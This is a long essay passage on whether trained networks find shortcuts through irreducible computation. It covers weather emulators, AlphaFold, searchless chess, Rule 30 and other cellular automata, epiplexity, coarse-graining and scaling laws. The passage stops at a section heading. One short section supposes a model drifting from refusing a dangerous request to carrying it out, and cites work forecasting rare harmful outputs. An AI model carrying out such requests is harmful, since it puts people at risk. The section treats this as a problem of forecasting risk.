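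Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran both on ordinary processors and reported the cost of each three-day experiment:

| | Steps to cover 24 hours | Core-hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, 2.5 km cells | 19,200 | 1,300,000 |
| ICON, 20 km cells | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1 | 16 |

After three days, the errors in upper-level winds were similar in all the experiments, with Pangu's slightly the smallest. Pangu did about 180 times less work than the solver on a similar grid and about 80,000 times less than the solver on the fine one. Part of the difference is because Pangu doesn't predict rain or snow.

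Forecasting centres now use emulators every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its emulator, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). An ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely weather, followed in July. ECMWF says this ensemble runs over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports gains in forecast skill of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble, but worse results high in the atmosphere. ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

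The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs emulators alongside its solvers. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one emulator makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources of the older system.

These savings range from a factor of 10 to 1,000, and researchers also quote speed-ups of 10,000 to 100,000 times. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A solver can finish sooner by using more processors, so energy and core-hours measure work better than waiting time does.

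None of these factors grows with the length of the forecast. ICON on its 20-kilometre grid takes 2,400 steps per forecast day and Pangu takes one, whether the forecast covers a day or a month. The formal definition of irreducibility ignores constant factors, so Pangu has no shortcut by that standard.

An emulator saves more computation when the simulation it replaces is more detailed. Making ICON's cells eight times narrower should take 512 times the work, because there are 64 times as many cells and eight times as many steps. The measured increase was about 450-fold. An emulator that predicts only the large-scale weather can stay the same size even as the solver's grid gets finer. It is a shortcut to a coarse-grained outcome, which is what matters to most users of a forecast.

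### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig asked whether Pangu had learned how the atmosphere responds to tiny disturbances. In physics-based simulations, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. They multiply within hours in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales until they affect weather worldwide. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the measurements are. Without this effect, errors might double about once a day whatever their size, and measurements a thousand times better would always add ten days to a forecast.

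The researchers started several forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty, and tracked the variance in wind between the forecasts. The variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours in ICON, run with 2.5-kilometre cells, but only 3.1-fold in three days in Pangu. Taken at face value, Pangu's behaviour implies that better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

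Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six AI models of different designs. In some, like Pangu, errors did not grow fast. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise and was spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. Two models lost the fast growth entirely when run on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Selz and Craig blame the training data, which are reconstructions of past weather. The errors in these reconstructions are about a thousand times larger than the test disturbances, so the data don't show how smaller errors grow.

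Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also trace the problem to the training data, but they blame coarse-graining. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different selections of data from a standard test system, in which eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When a network was trained on every variable at every solver step, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they should, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

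Pangu had the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network alone gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its 1-hour network alone gave them for 2.0 days, with error growth closer to ICON's. The 1-hour network may have done worse simply because it needs 24 times as many passes and each adds some error, and this comparison alone can't rule that out. The test system is better evidence because the researchers could add or remove the fast variables without changing the time step. The test system also contains no reconstructed weather, which counts against the explanation that Selz and Craig prefer.

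Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that an emulator learns the average effect of small, fast processes on large-scale weather without following them. If they're right, leaving out these processes reduces computation and also makes the forecast more accurate, because errors grow fastest in them.

Newer emulators generate a range of forecasts by design. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the paper reports that the models reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the evidence for this comes essentially from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three started with about as much variation as the atmosphere allows. The test is also limited to forecasts that began on a single day in June 2021.

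Selz and Craig see no sign that the emulators' missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts. Errors in today's starting measurements are so large that they grow in another way, which the emulators reproduce well. The butterfly effect would dominate only if those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. But a scientist who used an emulator to estimate how far ahead weather can ever be forecast would get the wrong answer. An emulator can match a solver on the tasks it was trained for and still be wrong about the effect of a small change in the starting state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also point to studies in which emulators failed to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data.

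### Proteins: the shape without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually within a fraction of a second. To simulate this, a program repeatedly calculates the forces between atoms and uses them to work out where the atoms will be about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) later. Simulating a millisecond of folding therefore takes about 500 billion steps.

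AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's folded structure without simulating any of the steps of folding. It takes the protein's amino acid sequence, together with similar sequences from other organisms, and outputs the position of each atom, typically within minutes. The similar sequences help because positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein. In a contest on newly measured structures, its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

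The computation saved is hard to express as a ratio because nobody could simulate the folding of most proteins. Researchers instead measured structures in a laboratory, which could take months or years. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 of these measured structures, so the training data came from physical folding and did not have to be simulated.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded structure, but not the order in which parts of the chain fold, how long folding takes or where it can go wrong. It usually gives a single shape, although many proteins switch between several as they work, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also models the molecules a protein binds to, such as DNA and drugs, but its output is still a static structure.

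BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, predicts some of the motion. It generates thousands of separate shapes an hour on one graphics processor, aiming to produce each about as often as the real protein adopts it. The shapes come in no particular order, so they don't show the path from one to another. The training data included over 200 milliseconds of simulated motion. At two femtoseconds a step, that is about 100 trillion steps of the calculation BioEmu replaces.

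AlphaFold's shortcut may also depend on which proteins exist. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, and an arbitrary chain of amino acids may not have a stable shape to predict. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram raises this possibility by asking how a network would do on random sequences. He leaves the question open, and notes that judging a network on proteins that biology doesn't produce might be unfair.

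### Chess: a move without the search

Chess engines choose a move by looking ahead. Stockfish, one of the strongest, examines tens of thousands of positions or more in a fraction of a second, following promising lines of play and scoring the positions they lead to. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how much of this search a network could replace.

Researchers collected 10 million chess games played online and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the highest, without searching through the opponent's replies.

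The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 at fast chess against people on the website Lichess. It did much worse against other programs. In the researchers' own tournament, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, which provided its training data, was rated 2706 with the same 50 milliseconds per move considered. That gap implies the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. In the same tournament, search raised the rating of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero to 2502, from 1853 when it relied only on its network's evaluation of positions.

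The network also had trouble finishing games. When it rated several moves as certain to win, it could switch between them without making progress, so the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions. Because its input contained only the current board, the network couldn't detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

The network replaces a long chain of steps with 16 layers, which greatly reduces serial depth, but it is doubtful that this reduces total work. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each symbol it reads, and a chess position takes about 80 symbols, so scoring one move takes about 43 billion operations. A single processor core does perhaps 5 billion in 50 milliseconds. On this rough count, the network does more arithmetic than the search it imitates, and it also plays worse. It can still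 be quick, because a graphics processor does many of the operations at once.

In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that when chess is generalized to boards of any size, the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. No network of modest size can therefore play perfectly on every board. The theorem does not cover playing well on the usual 64 squares, which is the transformer's only task.

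### Counting the work saved

An emulator's running cost leaves out the work that went into making it. Let S be the cost of one run of the original calculation, E the cost of one run of the emulator, D the cost of producing the training data and T the cost of training. After N runs, the emulator has saved work overall only if:

N × (S − E) > D + T

Pangu's developers trained each of its four networks for 16 days on 192 graphics processors, so T was about 295,000 processor-hours. If we arbitrarily count one hour on a graphics processor as 100 core-hours, T was about 29.5 million core-hours. Pangu would save that much computation after about 10,000 experiments of the kind that Selz and Craig ran on the 20-kilometre grid. A centre that issues dozens of long forecasts every day would run that many within a few years at most.

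D is harder to assign. Weather emulators are trained on complete maps that physics-based models produced from decades of observations. Scientists made these maps for other purposes, so it seems unfair to count all the work of making them against an emulator, but no emulator of this kind could exist without them. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told reporters that the agency's savings exclude the energy used in training, and that much of the new models' skill comes from data produced mainly by the older ones.

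Learned weather models usually still need some of the older physics-based calculation for every forecast. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the current weather, which a physics-based system produces by combining new observations with its own short forecast. ECMWF still starts the second version of its ensemble emulator from this estimate, and ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes this as the normal arrangement for systems now in operation. Researchers are trying to remove this dependence, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations.

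In the chess experiment, producing the training data took about 24 years of processor time at 50 milliseconds per example. If the rough count above is right, E is larger than S, so no number of games would save enough arithmetic to make up for it.

Even counting the computation used in training, an emulator is more than a store of past answers. Looking up a stored result takes little computation but works only for cases that someone has already computed. All three kinds of network give good answers for weather, proteins and positions that were not in their training data, so they must have learned regularities that the original calculation doesn't use.

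### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram argues that such successes are consistent with computational irreducibility. In his view, every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, like those he expects in trained networks, and neural networks are a new way to find them.

Weather fits this description well. Large-scale patterns a few days ahead seem to form a pocket of reducibility, while the growth of tiny errors in storm clouds lies outside it. The experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues improve on Wolfram's account by identifying what makes the pocket possible and showing that forecasts get worse as the researchers restore the missing detail.

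With proteins, Wolfram goes further and suggests that the network succeeds partly because people judge it by human standards, such as whether a protein has the right general shape, much as they judge whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. This is less convincing, because the contest that made AlphaFold famous scored predictions by the distances between predicted and measured atoms. His claim that the network doesn't capture everything about a protein is better supported. In the few examples he shows, the predictions matched experiments well for simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones.

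Chess is a harder test because nobody knows how much search good play requires on a standard board. The transformer's results suggest that much of a position's value can be judged without looking ahead, but that missing the rest is enough to lose most games against an engine that looks ahead.

Wolfram's reading is weak because it can fit any result. He can attribute a network's success to a pocket of reducibility and its failure to irreducibility. For example, he trained a fairly simple network to predict the paths of three bodies moving under gravity. It did well on simple paths and badly on complicated ones, and he counts this as evidence that the problem is irreducible. But the failure shows only that this network found no shortcut. In 2019 Breen and colleagues restricted the problem to three equal masses that start at rest and move in a plane for a limited time. Their network gave accurate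 paths up to 100 million times faster than a solver.

Wolfram concedes that it isn't clear in advance how much the pockets of reducibility matter for the things people care about. His disagreement with those who think learned systems are mostly reducible is really about this question, and settling it would require knowing how often emulators succeed.

Published examples can't show what share of these calculations trained networks can skip, because researchers mostly publish the emulators that worked. They also choose problems, such as weather, proteins and chess, that have unusually plentiful data and clear measures of success. Wolfram's essay is biased the other way. He openly reports failures, including those of networks trained to predict cellular automata, but he picked several of his examples because he already suspected they were irreducible. A fairer estimate would require listing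 the calculations before anyone tried to emulate them, and reporting every attempt.

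## Does a simple rule make behaviour predictable?

The last step of the reply to Wolfram is an inference from simple functions to predictable behaviour. If simplicity were enough, every process with a simple rule would have a shortcut. Elementary cellular automata are a good test of this because their rules are about as simple as rules can be and anyone can check what they do.

### Rule 30 as a polynomial

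Rule 30 sets a cell's next value to p + q + r + qr modulo 2, where q is the cell's current value and p and r are the values of its left and right neighbours. This formula has four terms and all three properties that Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick look for in physics: low order (degree 2), locality and symmetry.

The low order doesn't last when the rule runs for more than one step. Label five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d and e. After one step, the middle three have these values:

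b′ = a + b + c + bc

c′ = b + c + d + cd

d′ = c + d + e + de

The second step applies the same formula to these results, so the middle cell becomes b′ + c′ + d′ + c′d′. Modulo 2, a term added to itself gives 0, and a cell multiplied by itself stays the same. Multiplying out gives 28 terms, of which 18 cancel:

c″ = a + d + e + bd + be + cd + ce + de + bde + cde

If only the middle cell starts black, c is 1 and the rest are 0, so every term is 0. This matches Rule 30's pattern from that start, where the centre cell of row 2 is white.

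Rule 30's formula has four terms and degree 2 after one step, ten terms and degree 3 after two, and 30 terms and degree 5 after three. Rule 150 lacks the product qr, so its formula, which is a + c + e after two steps, stays at degree 1 however long the rule runs. After t steps of Rule 30, a cell can depend on 2t + 1 starting cells, and a polynomial in that many cells can have up to 2^(2t+1) terms.

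This growth doesn't prove that Rule 30 has no shortcut, because a long polynomial can have a short equivalent. For example, the ten terms above equal a + (1 + b + c)(d + e + de), so the cell takes the value of a, flipped if b and c are equal and at least one of d and e is black. The reduction is larger for the determinant, a number used in solving systems of equations. Written out for an n by n table, it has n! terms, but a standard method computes it in about n³ operations. Nobody has found a regrouping for Rule 30 that keeps working as the number of steps grows.

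### A quadratic energy with a hard minimum

Physics has hard problems with simple Hamiltonians too. A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point in opposite ways, with no regular pattern. In the Ising version, each spin s is +1 or −1, and the energy is:

H = −[sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over neighbouring pairs]

J is positive for a pair of spins whose energy is lower when they agree, and negative for a pair whose energy is lower when they differ. The energy has degree 2 and is local. If every J is positive, the lowest-energy arrangement is obviously the one with all the spins pointing the same way. Mixed signs create conflicts. If J is negative for every pair among three spins, at least one pair must still agree, because each spin has only two possible values. Finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a large sample means finding the best compromise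 among a huge number of such conflicts, and even 100 spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements.

In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest energy on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems efficiently, such as planning the shortest delivery route, for which nobody has found such a method. On a flat grid with no external magnetic field, the Hamiltonian (the formula for the energy) has the same form and degree, but an efficient method exists, so we can't judge from the degree whether the problem is hard.

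Spin glasses are a less clear example than Rule 30 because each pair of spins has its own coupling J, so they lack symmetry, and because NP-hardness describes the worst cases. Even when the lowest-energy arrangement is hard to find, its energy per spin can be predicted for large samples. It hardly varies from one large sample to another, and in the standard model where every pair interacts, it approaches about −0.763 in the usual units.

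### Skipping 48 steps

Neural networks might find shortcuts for simple rules that people have missed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and output the row 48 steps later. The transformers had the same design as the language model GPT-2, with one to nine layers. The researchers first ran each rule for 1,000 steps and used the resulting rows as inputs, to avoid the untypical patterns that follow a random start.

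They compared three rules:

| Rule | New value of the cell (modulo 2) | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 + p | learned quickly |
| 30 | p + q + r + qr | no progress |
| 54 | p + q + r + pr | slow, continuing progress |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the flipped value of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the flips cancel and the whole row has moved 48 places to the right, so the network only has to learn where to copy from.

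The formulas for Rules 30 and 54 differ by one letter. They have the same degree and the same number of terms, and both rules are local and symmetric, so the argument from physics gives no reason to expect different results. Rule 54, however, produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn how these patterns behave, but these networks found nothing comparable to learn in Rule 30.

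The failure to predict 48 steps of Rule 30 is weaker evidence of irreducibility than it seems, because a nine-layer network would have to compute more than five steps per layer to run the rule. When Finzi and colleagues asked for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the result as well as possible. It did worse at working out the starting row from the result, and the gap persisted. In the 48-step experiment, networks of this size found no shortcut, but a larger network might find one, or might have room to run the rule.

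Neural networks can learn the rule itself, so that isn't the obstacle. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict four consecutive steps of an automaton, but withheld the correct output for some of the possible neighbourhoods. The networks could infer a missing output only from the errors that a wrong guess caused in later steps. Some networks trained on Rule 30 recovered all the missing outputs. Inferring a rule from such indirect evidence is quite different from skipping 48 applications of it.

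### Structure and apparent randomness

To describe what the networks learned from each rule, Finzi and colleagues introduce a measure called epiplexity. It uses the same trade-off between a model and its corrections that Marty and colleagues used to predict which feature a network will learn, but with a time limit. The model is now a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset X. Among all programs that finish within T steps, the sender chooses the one with the smallest expected total:

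|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the chosen program, |P|, is the epiplexity. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

The test set for each rule contained 100 million output symbols. For Rule 30, a sender with enough time can send a program that runs the rule, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits and needs no corrections. If the time limit is too short for that and there is no shortcut, the best program treats every cell as a coin toss, and the corrections take 100 million bits. The program is short in both cases, so the epiplexity stays close to zero, but the apparent randomness rises from zero to the maximum. Rule 15 has little epiplexity or apparent randomness. For Rule 54, the best program is longer because it describes the travelling patterns, which saves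 more bits in corrections than it adds to the program.

All three rules are simple by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, because it ignores running time. Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures how long a short program must run to produce its output, but not what an observer with limited time could learn from that output.

Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks. The easier method measures the area between the curve of the network's loss (its average prediction error) and the loss's final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.2 bits per symbol over 10 million symbols. The area is half of 0.8 × 10 million, so the estimate is 4 million bits. A loss that never falls, as with Rule 30, gives an area of zero, and one that falls almost at once gives a small area.

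The researchers acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher and adds up the bits needed to describe those data to the student. The easier method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods' estimates correlate well across datasets. The ranking of the three rules is therefore more trustworthy than any particular number of bits. The ranking applies to transformers trained in this way rather than to every possible program.

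### When the shortcut is longer than the rule

No model can predict data better than the process that produced it, so an observer with enough compute to run that process and, where necessary, work backwards through it never needs a more complicated model. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with less compute may need one, and they support the argument with two experiments on automata.

In one experiment, researchers ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Hiding cells adds almost nothing to the program that generates the data. But the network, which predicts the result one cell at a time, then has to infer the hidden cells from those it has already seen. It eventually did this as well as possible, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network was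 testing every combination of their values (32 combinations for five cells). The estimated epiplexity also grew. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first, while the reader has to work out who did it from the clues.

The other experiment used 64 steps of Rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to run the rule.

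If this is right, the shortcut for Rule 54 is faster than running the rule but is a longer program, because it contains a catalogue of patterns and collisions. This is a problem for the reply, which depends on simplicity, predictability and ease of explanation going together. A network may predict with little computation because it has learned something far more complicated than the rule behind its data, and that would make the network harder to explain.

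The same trade-off may apply to natural data. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a much shorter program, such as a simulation of the basic laws of physics, might reproduce natural datasets, but that nobody could ever run it. A real learner therefore has to use longer descriptions. Finzi and colleagues also measured web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most learnable structure, but in all three such structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. Over 99% of the information in the images looked random to the networks.

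The theory is less developed than the experiments. The researchers expect that the best model within a given compute limit can be arbitrarily more complicated than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it. They do prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. They call this very modest compared with what natural data seem to contain.

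### Predicting less

The examples so far mostly involve predicting every cell or every spin, and physicists rarely need that much detail. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, give the example of the air in an office, whose pressure follows from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, although nobody could predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions. Even Rule 30 seems to have a similar regularity, since about half of the cells that Wolfram counted in its centre column are black.

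In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld look for exact versions of this idea in cellular automata. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and use a fixed recipe to replace each block with a single coarse cell. The coarse row needs its own rule, chosen so that running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining always gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. Because the two results match exactly, the coarse rule stays accurate however many steps it runs.

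Their best example is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell turns black if its three-cell neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. Each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three cells are black.

Finding the coarse rule requires knowing what can produce three black cells in a row. They depend on five cells in the previous row, which contain three overlapping neighbourhoods, and each of these must be 111, 100 or 001. If the first is 111, the second begins with 11 and must also be 111, and so must the third. If the first is 100, the second begins with 00 and must be 001, but then the third begins with 01, which isn't allowed. If the first is 001, the second begins with 01, which isn't allowed either. Three black cells in a row therefore come only from five black cells, five from seven, and seven from nine.

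So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. This is Rule 128, which turns a cell black only when it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, so we can tell whether a block will be all black after 300 steps of Rule 146 by checking whether the 603 cells centred on it are all black now.

The coarse description discards detail that matters at the small scale. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short stretch of Rule 146's starting row and found that the effects spread without limit. But if the change leaves the coarse row the same, the coarse row's whole future also stays the same.

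The prediction is always correct, but for a typical starting row it gives very little information about what Rule 146 is doing. If each starting cell is equally likely to be black or white, a block has a 1 in 512 chance of being all black after three steps and a 1 in 32,768 chance after six. The coarse picture is soon nearly all white, while the original rule continues to produce complicated patterns.

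Other coarse descriptions are more useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and obtain a three-state automaton whose states correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, which a traffic planner would want to know about.

### The rules that resisted

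Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 they could not coarse-grain. The others were Rules 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of all four made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both.

The figure of 240 includes easy successes, such as a coarse-graining of Rule 110 that Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial. Rule 110 is universal, but it can never produce the pattern 01010. One can replace each block of five cells with a coarse cell that is black if the block is 01010 and white otherwise. Every coarse cell is then white from the first coarse step onwards, which is the behaviour of Rule 0.

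The trick works for any rule with at least one pattern it can never produce, which is true of 226 of the 256 rules. The remaining 30 can produce every pattern. Fourteen of them have no product terms, so contributions add as they do in Rule 90. The other 16 are exactly the rules for which no coarse description was found. The count of 240 is therefore weaker evidence for predictability than it seems, although some of the 226 rules, such as Rule 146, also have less trivial coarse descriptions.

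Rule 30 can produce every pattern, so the trick fails for every block size. Its formula means that the left cell, p, equals the new value plus (q or r), modulo 2. Given any target row, we can therefore choose values for two neighbouring cells in the previous row and use the formula to fill in the cells to their left one at a time.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on the 16 rules because they lacked computing power. They could test every two-colour recipe for blocks of up to four cells, but the number of recipes rises from 65,534 for blocks of four to about 4.3 billion for blocks of five. They also argued that almost every automaton should have a coarse description at a large enough scale, because its rule for large blocks is highly structured. Part of their numerical evidence, a count of the patterns that a rule can't produce, is irrelevant to Rule 30. In another part,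 they excluded the most lopsided recipes, such as the one used for Rule 110, and still found that structured rules are easier to coarse-grain. They may be right, but they haven't shown that Rule 30 has a coarse description.

They also found a better universal example than Rule 110, a 14-state automaton that can imitate every other automaton. They filled in the unused entries of its rule so that cells stay as they are. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gave a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes, and which keeps track of only three kinds of lasting structure. So a system that is irreducible in full detail can still allow exact predictions about something less trivial than a missing pattern.

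### Loss and capability

Language models have a large-scale regularity of their own. A model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, following a scaling law of this form:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are constants fitted to smaller models. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In one well-known fit that Finzi and colleagues use, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Multiplying the parameters by ten then reduces the second term to 46% of its former value, and multiplying the data by ten reduces the third to 52%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, which didn't require predicting any individual weight.

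Individual capabilities have been harder to forecast. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. They found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Part of the difficulty is that errors compound over many steps. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task. Researchers could forecast the jump by measuring accuracy on each step, but only if they knew in advance which steps the task requires.

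Gray trained 80 networks on Rule 150 for 50 passes through the data, withholding one neighbourhood from each and varying both the missing neighbourhood and the random starting weights. Only eight networks learned the missing output. Accuracy on it stayed near zero until accuracy on the other neighbourhoods passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Longer training helped many of the networks that had failed, but accuracy on the other neighbourhoods alone would have given little warning of when a network would learn the missing output.

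A lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games written as moves followed by the final board, and others on games with the board first. The board-first networks had a higher loss because recovering the moves from the final position is harder. But after further training on new tasks, they judged positions more accurately than the other networks and solved puzzles equally well. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder format forced the networks to learn more about the board. The networks were small and the tasks narrow, so these results can't show how often this happens in large language models.

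### Which predictions matter?

A language model's average loss has no direct connection to what people care about, whereas pressure and temperature are useful because they determine whether a boiler bursts or a hand gets burned. Suppose a dangerous request turns up once in every 10 million tokens, and a change in training shifts the model's predictions at that point by 10 bits. The average loss changes by a millionth of a bit, which is too small for any scaling law to detect, although the model may have gone from refusing the request to carrying it out.

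Rare behaviour can have regularities too. In 2025 Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each request in a sample was to produce harmful behaviour. The highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This is the best example in support of the reply, because the forecast is about something people do care about. It estimates how bad the worst cases are likely to be, but it doesn't identify which request will cause harm, and it assumes that future requests resemble those in the sample.

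Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that a coarse description is both a fact about the system and a choice by the observer. The system determines which coarse descriptions work, and the observer chooses among those. For an automaton with small blocks, a computer can check every candidate description. Nobody has a comparable list of the descriptions that work for a language model, so developers can't look up whether they can predict the behaviour they worry about.

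Like a safety guarantee, the trivial result for Rule 110 states that a certain pattern will never occur. But an observer of Rule 110 can pick any pattern that the rule excludes, whereas a developer has to start with the behaviour that people fear and find out whether the model will ever produce it.

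## Do trained networks contain mechanisms short enough to state?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out, from a model's weights, what procedure the model follows. This is one way to find out whether the model will ever do something, but it is realistic only if the procedure is short enough to state. Wolfram's experiments suggest that it usually isn't, though researchers have written down the procedures that several small networks learned.

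### Wolfram's rule arrays

An ordinary cellular automaton applies the same rule everywhere. In a rule array, training picks the rule for each cell at each step from a small set, often just two rules. Wolfram treats these choices as a simplified version of a neural network's weights.

For example, a very small array might have three input cells, p, q and r. Each later cell combines two values using either And, which outputs 1 if both are 1, or Xor, which outputs 1 if exactly one is. The first step combines p with q, and q with r. The second step combines the two results. If every cell uses Xor, the output is (p + q) + (q + r) modulo 2, which equals p + r, the formula for Rule 90. If the cell that combines q and r uses And instead, the output is p + q + qr modulo 2, which differs from Rule 90 for six of the eight possible inputs.

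Wolfram trains rule arrays by random mutation. He changes the rule in one cell, runs the array on the training examples, and keeps the change unless it makes the results worse. In the small array with six errors, changing And to Xor removes all six. But if the first change turns the p–q cell from Xor to And, the errors fall to two, and from there changing any one cell adds errors.

In larger arrays, many changes don't affect the result, so training can keep exploring, and Wolfram finds that it usually succeeds. He evolved arrays in which the pattern grown from one black cell dies out after exactly 30 or 50 steps. After 50,000 mutations, another array approximated a function that jumps between fixed values, and others computed Boolean functions of three inputs. He also trained arrays to pass data through a narrow middle section and roughly restore it. A similarly simplified transformer learned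 to continue a sine wave but failed on a more complicated curve.

Most of the trained arrays look random, and each run produces a different one. For the 50-step task, Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, but mutation normally didn't find it. He also hand-built an array for Rule 30's formula, with a layout that was easy to follow, but it was considerably larger than those mutation found. From results like these, he concludes that training picks up irreducible processes that happen to work.

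### Does a messy array have to be irreducible?

Wolfram's essay doesn't prove that any of the trained arrays is irreducible, and for some of them the claim is hard to make sense of. An array that computes a Boolean function of three inputs has only eight possible input combinations, so a table with eight entries predicts its output perfectly, however tangled the array looks. The formal definition of irreducibility also doesn't apply to a trained array, because its size is fixed.

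Appearances are also a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists. Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's first arrays, produces patterns that look random, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact shortcut for part of its behaviour. Rule 30 shows that being able to state a mechanism is different from being able to predict its results, and Wolfram's pictures bear mainly on whether a mechanism can be stated.

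It is also unclear how much of the mess comes from training by mutation. Wolfram tried a method closer to gradient descent, starting from a uniform array and always making the best available change. It produced what he calls a very "mechanical" solution when the task was to reach a given lifetime, but it got stuck when the task was to learn a function. He also trained ordinary neural networks with about 100 weights and found their intermediate values just as hard to interpret, so his case doesn't depend entirely on rule arrays. But he judged these networks mostly from plots of their values, and a different plot of the same network can reveal order that the first one hid.

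### Adding on a circle

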